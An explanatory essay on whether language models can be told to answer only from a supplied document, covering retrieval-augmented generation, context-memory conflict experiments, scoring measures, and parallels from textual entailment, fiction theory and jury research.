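# Can a language model be told to ignore what it already knows?

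## The instruction and the two sources of a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. People who use these models, and developers who build products on them, often want an answer drawn only from one particular document, so they ask for this in the prompt, the text they give the model. The model may not be able to comply, because it has already learned a great deal about the world from its training.

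The experiments in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) use prompts like this one, which has a text, an instruction and a question: "The capital of France is London. Only listen to the context ..." The prompt supplies the answer "London". "Paris" isn't in the prompt, but almost any current model would give that answer if it saw only the question. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably wants "London", even though it is false.

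### Where "Paris" comes from

Developers make a language model by feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The training text contains many sentences in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", so weights that predict those sentences well will also produce "Paris" when a user asks for the capital, even though nobody entered that fact by hand. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that a model may learn a good deal about the world this way, although the training objective rewards only plausible text.

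Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its trained weights, or parameters, alone. Researchers measure it by closed-book question answering, in which the model gets the question and no document. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) used this method on models of up to about 11 billion parameters to test whether larger models store more knowledge. Researchers can check that the knowledge comes from the training text by changing that text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% on one closed-book test after ordinary training and 3.9% after training on anonymized text.

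Parametric knowledge also has an end date, called the knowledge cutoff, after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI lists June 1, 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Anything more recent has to come from outside the training data.

### Where "London" comes from

The other source is the context, which is the text supplied in the prompt apart from the instruction and the question, such as a contract or a news article. A user can paste it in by hand, but in many products software adds it through a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to a course page from Aalto University, the user submits a question, the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from the full prompt.

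The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One component, the retriever, turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picked out the passages whose numbers best matched the question's, typically five or ten of them during training. A second component, the generator, was a language model with 400 million parameters, and it received the question and a passage simply joined end to end. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

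$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the retrieved passages, $p_\eta$ is the weight that the retriever gives each passage, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the generator gives the answer once it has the question and that passage as input. Lewis and colleagues called the collection of passages "non-parametric memory", and its attraction was that they could replace it as the world changed without retraining the generator. They called $\theta$, the generator's weights, "parametric memory". The symbol is worth a second look, because $\theta$ is also what processes the passage. The formula has no other component that reads.

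In 2020, Lewis and colleagues wanted both the model's parametric memory and the retrieved passages to contribute to its answers. On one set of questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, and they counted this in its favor. Excluding parametric knowledge is an additional requirement, which developers usually state in plain English.

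### How people word the instruction

LlamaIndex is a software framework for connecting models to a developer's own documents. Its default prompt, shown in LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization*, contains the sentence "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query." LangChain, another such framework, has a template called *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL* with the same phrase about prior knowledge, so a developer may send the instruction without having written it. The LlamaIndex page demonstrates the effect using an essay by the investor Paul Graham as the only document. When the model was asked "Who is Joe Biden?", its answer was that the provided information had no details about him. After the template was changed to let the model also use its own knowledge, the same question produced two paragraphs of biography.

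OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends a stricter form of the instruction, which begins "Only use the documents in the provided External Context" and tells the model to respond with a fixed refusal when the documents don't answer the question, even if the user insists. The guide also offers a looser version that lets the model add basic knowledge when it is confident, because some questions need outside knowledge "to connect concepts or make logical jumps". Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide to avoiding fluent but false output, recommends telling Claude models to use the provided documents and not their general knowledge.

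These wordings differ in meaning. "Only use the documents" identifies the permitted source, while "not prior knowledge" excludes a source. Taken literally, the second wording would also exclude the model's knowledge of English, since that comes from its training too.

### Why they give it

The most common reason to tell a model to ignore what it knows is that the document it is given is newer than the model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*. The context named Elon Musk as the owner and CEO of Twitter, but a version of GPT-3.5 with older training data still answered that the CEO was Jack Dorsey. Their second reason is information extraction, where the user wants the facts in the text regardless of what the model could supply from memory.

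Errors matter more in summaries of professional documents. The benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues contains 1,719 prompts written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and an instruction to use only that document. One prompt is a question about what a federal appeals court concluded about medical marijuana prosecutions, and another is a request for a summary of a study of pregnancy after forty. A response fails if even one informative claim in it lacks support in the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the same prompts but changed the judge models. The documents came from the web, so some may have been in a model's training data, and their text would then be to some degree in the weights as well as in the context.

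Such a benchmark measures context-faithfulness, which is how far an output states what the context supports, whether or not the context is true. Lawyers want more than context-faithfulness. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts an answer as misgrounded if it relies on a document from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it reproduces that document perfectly.

Teachers and AI developers use models to grade answers against an answer key. The model is supposed to follow the key even where it would have answered differently. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests this by replacing the answer in the key with a different one and checking whether the marks change to match.

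Fiction can also require a model to ignore facts it has. *About the Unreal* (2025) observes that people assess the sentence "Superman is strong" within a fictional setting, and the same goes for an alternative history in which Nelson lost at Trafalgar. Someone writing that history needs a model that will leave out the real battle. The prompts in *PICTURE* (2026) ask a model to answer as a named character who is unaware of certain events in the story. In that case, the facts to leave out are in the context rather than the weights.

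The most demanding use is forecasting. Testing a model on future events means waiting for them to happen, so researchers ask about past events and tell the model to use only what was knowable before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) does this with 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In this method, which it calls simulated ignorance, the prompt asks the model to act as if it lacked knowledge that it has. True ignorance means that the model's training data never contained the fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) examines the version used in finance, where an analyst declares a historical date to test a model on past events. These prompts need not include any document, and a correct answer proves little, because a model that remembers that a share price fell can "forecast" the fall without any skill.

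Many tasks instead require a model to use what it already knows. Minder and colleagues describe a user who gives a model a newspaper opinion piece and asks first for its main argument, then for criticisms of that argument. The model should base its first answer on the article, but its criticisms would be of little help if they drew only on the article.

### How researchers build and score a conflict

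If the context in the opening prompt had been "The capital of France is Paris", we couldn't tell whether the answer "Paris" came from the context or from the model's memory. Researchers therefore look for a context-memory conflict, where the context supports a different answer from the one the model gives without it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between two passages in the same prompt, and from inconsistencies within the weights that show up when someone rephrases a question. Researchers usually create a context-memory conflict by writing a counterfactual context, which deliberately states something false.

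Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established the standard form of the test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, and later teams have mostly refined its steps.

The first step is to find out what the model answers without the document. Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that the model gets right. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, keep wrong answers too, reasoning that false beliefs are in the weights as much as true ones, and discard only the cases where the model replies that it doesn't know. Because a single reply may be a fluke, they also have the model write out the background to its answer, ask again with that passage as the context, and drop the items on which the answer changes. On one set of questions, this removed between 2.3% and 16.6% of the items, depending on the model. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025),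 in *Task Matters*, require the model to take the same side under several phrasings and to reject the contrary claim, but still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model believes.

This step can miss facts the model knows. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found that models answer substantially more questions correctly when software restricts their output to a list of real entities. Missing some facts does little harm to a conflict test, since those items can be dropped, but it matters more to anyone trying to show that a model does *not* know a fact.

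The next step is to create a document that contradicts what the model knows. Longpre and colleagues took a passage that contained the right answer and swapped in another name, so that it said the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in April 1917. The swap is easy, but it leaves clues to the original answer. Xie and colleagues show a passage edited this way in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a new passage around the false answer. In one of these, the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, which has the royal palace and is listed as the capital on the government's website. A second model then checks that the passage supports the false answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) replaces the passage with a single plain statement, such as one that names the wrong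 director for a film.

The last step is to ask the question again with the document placed before it, and to sort the replies by whether they give the context's answer, the remembered answer, or neither. The table shows possible results for ten invented items that all passed the first step.

| Question | Answer without the document | Answer in the document | Answer with the document | Counts as |
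|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | Paris | London | London | context |
| Largest planet? | Jupiter | Saturn | Saturn | context |
| Author of *Hamlet*? | Shakespeare | Marlowe | Shakespeare | memory |
| Sport played at Wimbledon? | tennis | badminton | badminton | context |
| Currency of Japan? | yen | won | won | context |
| Year of the first Moon landing? | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | context |
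| Painter of the *Mona Lisa*? | Leonardo | Raphael | Leonardo | memory |
| Longest river in South America? | Amazon | Orinoco | Orinoco | context |
| Inventor of the telephone? | Bell | Edison | "I can't be sure" | neither |
| Main language of Brazil? | Portuguese | Spanish | Spanish | context |

The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the context's answer, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Many papers report a different number, the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues:

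$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original, remembered answer and $p_s$ the share with the substitute from the document. For the ten items, the memorization ratio is 2 / (2 + 7), about 22%. The ratio and the context-following rate can change by different amounts because the ratio leaves out replies that give neither answer. If three of the seven context answers became "I can't be sure", the context-following rate would fall from 70% to 40%, while the memorization ratio would rise only to 33%. For this reason Jeripity Venkata repeats the analysis twice, counting every "neither" reply first as memory and then as context.

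Some replies are also hard to sort, such as "London according to the text, though really it's Paris", which contains both answers. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model choose one of the two answers or "Uncertain".

A high rate does not show that the instruction had any effect, since a model might copy from the document without being told to. To find out, a researcher has to run the same items with different instructions. Jeripity Venkata's prompts include one with only the document and the question, one that adds "Based ONLY on document", and one that adds "Use your own knowledge". Minder and colleagues build the comparison into the score by counting an item as correct only if the model answers "London" when told to follow the context and "Paris" when told to ignore it.

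All of these scores are based on the final answer, which is not enough for some of the people described above. The instruction can be read in three ways. A model satisfies the answer-level reading if its final answer is the one the context gives. It satisfies the support-level reading if every claim in its output follows from the context for a reader with ordinary language and common knowledge. It satisfies the ignorance-level reading only if it answers as it would if it had never learned the excluded facts. The conflict test bears on the answer-level reading, the benchmark of Jacovi and colleagues illustrates the support-level reading, and anyone who tests forecasts on past events needs the ignorance-level reading. A model could satisfy one reading and fail another, so whether it can be told to ignore what it already knows may depend on the reading.

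## Whether reading can be separated from knowing

A simple argument seems to show that no model can obey an instruction to ignore what it knows, however the instruction is interpreted. Understanding a document requires knowing things it leaves out. There is no clear line between knowing what words mean and knowing facts about the world, so nobody can allow one and exclude the other. A language model stores both kinds of knowledge in the same weights it uses to read. A model that set aside everything it had learned could not read the document, so any model that reads it has already disobeyed the instruction.

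Each of these premises is well supported. Whether the conclusion follows from them depends on how much knowledge reading requires, and what kind.

### What readers bring to a text

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from psychology. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson published experiments with passages that use common words and simple sentences but make almost no sense until the reader learns the topic. Psychology Rocks' teaching page *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reproduces a passage about flying a kite, which includes the sentences "Birds seldom get too close" and "A rock will serve as an anchor".

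Another passage describes a procedure that begins with arranging things into groups, and its topic is washing clothes. Bransford and Johnson played it to three groups. People who were told the topic beforehand later recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas, compared with 2.8 for those who were never told and 2.7 for those told just after hearing it. Everyone presumably knew how to wash clothes, and the last group knew the topic by the time of the recall test, so the benefit must have come from using that knowledge while listening. *The Adventures of John Bransford*, a memorial essay, credits his experiments with showing that understanding is constructive, meaning that people build it partly from what they already know.

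Even a single word can take background knowledge to understand. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, argued in 1960 that computers would never translate well without human help. He reasoned, as Hirst (2013) recounts, that resolving ambiguity often takes encyclopedic knowledge that a computer could never have. His example was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader has to know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are to see that "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel was wrong that computers could never have such knowledge, but language models need it to get these sentences right, which supports the argument that reading depends on knowing.

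The second premise concerns the border between words and facts. Hobbs and Montazeri (2023), in *The Deep Lexical Semantics of Event Words*, consider the sentence "Russia is blocking oil from entering Ukraine". A reader concludes that oil cannot be delivered to Ukraine. Because "block", "enter" and "deliver" divide up the world in different ways, the reader needs a theory of the things these words describe, and rules that connect the words to it, to reach that conclusion. It is hard to decide whether such a theory is part of knowing English or of knowing elementary physics.

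The example of the French capital has the same difficulty. Suppose a document contains only the sentence "The government of France sits in London", and the user asks for the capital. Most readers would answer "London", because they assume that a capital is where the government sits. That assumption is a generalization about countries, though it looks like a definition. The Dutch government, for example, sits in The Hague, while the Dutch capital is Amsterdam. A reader needs to know something about countries to judge how safe the generalization is.

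Dictionaries also mix word knowledge with world knowledge. In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, Clark (2018) worked through about 20 inferences, most of which his own program had got wrong, and asked what a reader would have to know to draw each one. He looked for both kinds of knowledge mainly in the short definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary.

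### How much knowledge an inference may use

Researchers who build tests of reading have had to decide what counts as following from a text, because they need to tell annotators, the people who label their examples. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran a competition in recognizing textual entailment, in which each program received a short text and a hypothesis and had to decide whether the hypothesis followed from the text. They describe it in that year's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* from PASCAL, the European research network behind the competition.

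In formal logic, a text entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the text is true. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini used a looser test, in which the hypothesis has to follow from the text "as would typically be interpreted by people", and they assumed these people share background knowledge as well as a language. One of their texts, about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory, entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. Another, about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, entails that he died in 1993. The organizers point out that he could in theory have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but they told annotators to accept an inference that was very probable.

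Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the definition in the same year. They wanted a more precise one that would limit the use of world knowledge and separate what a sentence entails from what it merely suggests, as "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should be natural for people without training, and that researchers should model the inferences people make in practice instead of prescribing them. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) summarizes the dispute. Manning's talk *Robust Textual Inference* (2006) describes the goal as drawing conclusions from a text as a human would, with whatever common sense that takes.

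A developer who writes "use only the document" in a prompt needs the definition that Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch were asking for. If someone could list the kinds of knowledge that reading may draw on, the developer could add that list to the prompt. If Manning was right, there is no such list, and the developer has to rely on the model to read the instruction as a sensible person would.

Researchers have mostly followed Manning, according to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who gave their own raters only brief instructions. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, considers a text saying that costs rose more than expected at several airlines in a poll. The text supports the claim that some companies in the poll *reported* cost increases, because an ordinary person would accept this. The claim doesn't strictly follow, since every airline might have kept quiet about its costs.

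But annotators did get some rules about what knowledge they could use. The guidelines from the competition's second year, reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), let them assume that a company has a CEO, that a CEO is an employee and that an employee is a person. One item depends on knowing that a country's president is a citizen of that country. The guidelines for *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a later collection of labeled inferences, allow "common sense or widely-held world knowledge" and exclude inferences that need specialized knowledge or complex reasoning.

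These rules weaken the second premise. They draw the line between what nearly everyone knows and what only some people know, and all the knowledge they permit can be about the world. So nobody has to decide whether "a CEO is an employee" is a fact about a word or about companies. The line the rules draw is also blurry, but annotators can work with it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski measured how much people disagree about what follows from a sentence. They showed 500 sentence pairs from five existing collections to 50 people each, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings. For each pair, they fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings and tested them on ten held-back ratings. One model assumed a single true answer with random scatter around it, and the other allowed the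 ratings to cluster around several answers. For most pairs, the second model had no advantage. Where the two differed, the second usually predicted the held-back ratings better, which suggests that people disagreed about those pairs in a stable way that more ratings would not remove. A test of what "follows" from a document will therefore have some items with no single correct label.

There is one more rule from this literature that anyone trying to exclude a model's knowledge will find useful. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, require that the text and background knowledge together entail the hypothesis, and that the knowledge alone does not. With $T$ for the text, $K$ for the knowledge and $H$ for the hypothesis, this is

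$$T \cup K \models H \quad\text{and}\quad K \not\models H$$

where $\models$ means "entails" in the loose sense above. The second half blocks a model from answering a question about France out of memory and then attributing the answer to a cookery book. Taken literally, though, it blocks too much. If the document contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", then that claim fails the rule, because everyone knew it already. A definition of support needs to let a document support a familiar fact that it contains.

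### The three readings, defined

Let $c$ be the context, $q$ the question, $i$ the instruction and $y$ the model's output.

The answer-level reading requires only that the final answer in $y$ is the one that $c$ supports for $q$. The rest of $y$ and how the model reached the answer do not matter.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) provides the best available test for the support-level reading. A claim $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if a "generic hearer", an idealized ordinary listener, would affirm "According to $P$, $s$" with a chosen level of confidence. The support-level reading requires every claim in $y$ to be attributable to the context in this sense. The test gives the right result for the French capital, because the hearer would agree that according to a cookery book Paris is the capital of France if the book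 contains that information, but not otherwise. It also works for false documents, because the hearer doesn't have to believe the source.

Claims often depend on the conversation around them, so the test first has the rater expand the model's reply into a full sentence. For example, if a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the reply "25 years old" becomes a sentence about Harrison and the album. The source gives Harrison's date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the album's release, November 1968, but not his age. A hearer would still accept the claim, since working out an age takes only arithmetic.

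In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and they note that such knowledge varies from person to person. In practice, raters differ both in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test. Stable disagreements like those Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found are likely here too, so it makes sense to report support for a borderline claim as the share of raters who accept it.

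The ignorance-level reading compares two models. Let $E$ be the excluded facts, $\theta$ the weights that result from ordinary training, and $\theta_{-E}$ the weights that would have resulted from the same training on data without those facts. The reading requires that

$$p_{\theta}(y \mid i, c, q) = p_{\theta_{-E}}(y \mid c, q) \quad \text{for every possible output } y$$

In words, the instructed model must give each possible reply exactly as often as the ignorant model would. Exact equality is too much to ask, because two training runs on identical data already produce slightly different models. A workable version measures the distance between the two distributions,

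$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left| p_{\theta}(y \mid i, c, q) - p_{\theta_{-E}}(y \mid c, q) \right|$$

and requires it to be no larger than the distance between two such runs. It runs from 0, for identical behavior, to 1, for models that never give the same reply.

The ignorant model is also hard to specify. Deleting every sentence that names Paris as the capital of France would leave many others that imply it, such as reports of ambassadors arriving in Paris to present themselves to the French president. Deleting those too would remove much of French history, and the resulting model would differ from the original in many ways unrelated to capitals. Researchers can train small models on filtered text or use a model with an earlier knowledge cutoff, but both only approximate $\theta_{-E}$.

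An invented example shows how the readings differ. The context is a newspaper notice dated April 10, 1912: "The liner Titanic sailed from Southampton today. She will carry about 2,200 people, has lifeboats for 1,178, and is due in New York in seven days." The user tells the model to use only the notice and asks when the ship will reach New York. The ignorance-level reading excludes everything that happened after April 10.

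| Reply | Answer level | Support level | Ignorance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It never arrived. It sank on April 15." | fails | fails | fails |
| "April 17, at the end of its maiden voyage." | passes | fails | could pass |
| "April 17. It has lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard." | passes | passes | doubtful |
| "April 17." | passes | passes | could pass |

All three replies that give April 17 rely on knowledge from outside the notice, even if only knowledge of how to count days in a calendar. The support-level reading permits that, but it doesn't permit "maiden voyage", because the phrase, though true, isn't in the notice. On the ignorance-level reading the phrase may be harmless, because anyone who followed the news on April 10 knew this was the ship's first voyage.

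Every claim in the reply about lifeboats follows from the notice. But the user asked about the arrival date, and a model that had never learned of the sinking would rarely bring up lifeboats. One reply can't show this. Suppose the ignorant model mentions lifeboats in 2 of 100 replies and the instructed model in 40 of 100. Then $d$ is at least 0.38, and the instructed model fails this reading, although each of its replies may pass the other two. Its knowledge has affected what it mentions. In a forecast, knowledge could similarly affect how much weight a model gives to each piece of evidence.

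Ignorance does not guarantee support either, since a model that had never heard of the Titanic might still make up a pier number. An instructed model that made up pier numbers just as often would satisfy the ignorance-level reading but fail the support-level one.

### When the document is false

The notice was true when its imaginary author wrote it, so a reader could combine it with any other knowledge from before April 10. A reader can't do this with a counterfactual context. Suppose the document contains only the sentence "Paris is in England", and the user asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The whole city may have moved, including the tower. The sentence may be about an English village called Paris, in which case the tower is still in France. Or the border may be different because the English won a war. The reader can't tell which is meant from the document or the instruction.

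Philosophers of fiction have worked on this problem because every story leaves most of its world undescribed. In *Truth in fiction*, David Lewis (1978) considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. Something is true in the story if it is true in whichever of those worlds differ least from our own. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan (1980) proposed a similar rule, the principle of minimal departure, under which readers assume that a fictional world matches the real one except where the text forces a change. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories can therefore assume that Holmes has two nostrils.

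Under both rules, a reader keeps nearly everything they already know. A model that follows a false document sensibly must therefore use much of what it learned in training and change only what the document requires, which is close to the opposite of what "not prior knowledge" literally means. The rules also don't always produce one answer. For example, it is unclear whether a world where Paris was built in England is closer to ours than one where an English village is called Paris.

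Lewis also offered a second version, which compares the story with the world as its original community believed it to be. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) retells his example of a story in which Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper killed its victim by climbing a rope, something a real Russell's viper could not do. If facts about real snakes fill the story's gaps, Holmes may have been wrong, and Lewis observed that the story never quite confirms his solution. Holmes may have been right if the gaps are filled with what the first readers believed. Similarly, when a user gives a model a medical textbook from 1900 and asks what treatment it supports for a case it doesn't mention, someone has to decide whether the model should fill the gap with modern medicine or the medicine of 1900. Badura and Berto's *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* develops this second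 version by treating the reader as someone who revises their beliefs in make-believe, and adds impossible worlds to handle contradictory stories.

Swapping a name in a passage can leave traces of the original answer, so the passage contradicts itself. Suppose the edited passage about the American declaration of war names Taiwan as the enemy in its first paragraph but still names Germany in its last. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggests splitting an inconsistent story into consistent parts. A cautious reader would accept only what is true in every part, and so wouldn't accept either country as the enemy. Lewis came to prefer accepting whatever is true in at least one part, without combining the parts. For example, the Holmes stories place Watson's wound in his shoulder and also in his leg. On this view, each location is true in the stories, but it is not true in them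 that he had both wounds. A model that answers "Germany" about the edited passage would then be following the document as faithfully as one that answers "Taiwan", although a conflict test would count the answer as coming from memory.

The answer-level reading avoids most of these problems if the question asks only for the fact that the researcher changed. The document gives one answer to "Where is Paris?", which is England. Under the support-level reading, people may well disagree about whether the Eiffel Tower is in England according to the document. Under the ignorance-level reading, the researcher has to decide which related facts to exclude along with the changed one, which again raises the question of minimal departure. If $E$ contains only the location of Paris, a model could still know that the Eiffel Tower is in France and answer accordingly.

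### People who are told to disregard something

People also read and remember with a single brain, and psychologists have asked them to do much the same thing that the ignorance-level reading requires of a model. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who hadn't learned how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had learned that the British won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff hadn't asked them to ignore the outcome. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it, and their estimates still leaned toward the outcome they had read. They were largely unaware of the effect. Models also have a poor grasp of what they know, which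 matters most for prompts that set an earlier date.

Courts give a similar instruction when a jury hears evidence that the judge then rules inadmissible. In a typical experiment, mock jurors receive a trial summary. Some also see the inadmissible evidence with an order to disregard it, and others never see it. The comparison has the same form as the equation for the ignorance-level reading, with verdicts in place of outputs. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 such studies, with 8,474 participants. Despite the order, verdicts still tended to shift in the direction the evidence pointed. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

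This shows that an instruction can work on one reading and fail on another for the same person. A juror can avoid mentioning inadmissible evidence in the jury room and justify the verdict using only admissible evidence, yet reach a different verdict than they would have if they had never heard the inadmissible evidence. For people, then, the ignorance-level reading is by far the hardest of the three to follow. This doesn't predict what a language model will do, since a network and a brain may fail for different reasons.

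### What the argument rules out

The argument does rule out the most literal interpretation of "not prior knowledge", that the model may use nothing it learned in training. No system could obey that and still read. But no user wants that, and that interpretation isn't one of the three readings.

To rule out more, the argument would have to show that reading the document requires the excluded facts themselves, and reading usually doesn't require them. A reader of "The capital of France is London" needs to know what a capital is and that France is a country, but doesn't need to know about Paris. In one of Bentivogli and colleagues' examples, a news report calls the cyclist Lance Armstrong "the Texan". The phrase is easy for someone who knows where Armstrong comes from, but a reader who has never heard of him can work it out because the same sentence quotes the headline "Armstrong's Lie". In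 some cases, the facts needed for reading do overlap with the excluded ones. If a document describes talks that moved from Lyon to "the French capital", and the user has excluded the fact that Paris is the capital, the model cannot name the city where the talks ended. It can still answer "the French capital", which is all the document supports.

The third premise, about shared weights, is true but proves less than it seems to, because it concerns where a model stores its knowledge, while the instruction is about how the model uses it. The same weights can produce "Paris" from one prompt and "London" from another, because the output also depends on the prompt. Finding out whether the network still retrieves "Paris" before producing "London" would require measurements inside the network, but the answer-level reading doesn't depend on the result.

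So the argument does not affect the answer-level reading. A single case in which a model gives the document's false answer shows that a model can obey the instruction. The open questions are how often this happens and whether the instruction causes it. The argument does not affect the support-level reading either, because it allows the common knowledge needed to understand a document. Under that reading, reasonable people will disagree about some claims, and about more of them when the document is false than when it is true.

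The ignorance-level reading is harder to defend. The three premises don't rule out an instructed model that matches an ignorant one. But the excluded facts remain in the weights that process the document, and they can affect emphasis, confidence and choice of evidence without appearing in the output. Checking the model's answers, or even the support for each of its claims, cannot rule out this influence. Ruling it out requires a comparison with a model that never learned the facts.

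## What models do when a document contradicts them

A single reply of "London" shows that a model can satisfy the answer-level reading. Experiments have measured how often models do so, and for several years the results seemed to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models often kept their old answers after the passage had changed. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that models nearly always dropped their old answers.

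Neither team gave the models a firm instruction about which source to follow, and most of the later experiments didn't include one either. Their results are a baseline for judging what an instruction adds, and nearly all of them apply only to the answer-level reading.

### Swapped names

Longpre and colleagues further trained versions of T5, a text-generating network, on either Natural Questions, a collection of general questions, or NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles. Each input was a question joined to a passage, with no instruction. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly from the original passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with a different one and asked again.

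The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the NewsQA model did so in up to 75%. Many of the other replies matched neither answer. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these and found that nearly half were made up. One passage originally said that "El Pollo Loco" means "The Crazy Chicken", and the edited version gave the meaning as "Chile". The model answered "the oiled bird".

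Much of this memory came from the extra training. The memorization ratio, which is higher when a model relies more on memory, was 29.5% on questions the model had practiced on, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had come up in practice, and only 1.5% when the answers had never come up. Larger models relied more on memory. On the familiar questions and answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

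The passages used in the extra training mattered too. Longpre and colleagues trained some models on worse search results, which contained the answer less often, and these models later relied more on memory, which is reasonable if passages are unreliable. Models trained on passages that always contained the answer relied on memory less. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar result for a model that received many passages per question during training. That model's memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. So training can affect how much a model relies on memory or on a document before anyone gives it an instruction.

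### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on both passages with swapped names and passages ChatGPT had written to support a false answer. When names were swapped, the models tended to keep their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When given the passages ChatGPT had written, the models mostly gave the false answer.

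ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had one of 8.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, when two such passages were the only evidence. The ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across all eight models. The prompt's instruction was to answer "according to the given information (and your knowledge)", which favored the document but still allowed the use of memory.

Models didn't always follow a fluent document that contradicted them. StrategyQA is a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. On these questions, the ratio ranged from 2.6% to 44.9%.

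Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its original answer despite a fluent passage that contradicted it, and attributed 34 of them to problems with the passage or the question. One question asks which sport "EuroBasket 1953" plays. The false passage was supposed to support the answer "cycling", but it describes a basketball tournament that also had a cycling competition. A model that answers "basketball" is reading the passage correctly, but the scoring counts its answer as coming from memory.

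The models were much less likely to adopt a contradicting passage's answer when the prompt also included a passage supporting the remembered one. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 65.4% of the time with one passage on each side, and 75.4% with two on each side. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The order of the passages had a large effect on some models but almost none on GPT-4. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage did.

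### Why the results seemed opposed

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the earlier study's less coherent passages, in which swapping a name left clues to the original answer. Their evidence is good because they tested both kinds of passage on the same models.

But besides being more coherent, ChatGPT's passages were written to persuade. They assert the false answer outright and often invent support for it, such as a newspaper report, while a passage with a swapped name gives no argument for the false answer. The comparison shows that the text matters a great deal, but it can't separate the effect of coherence from that of persuasion.

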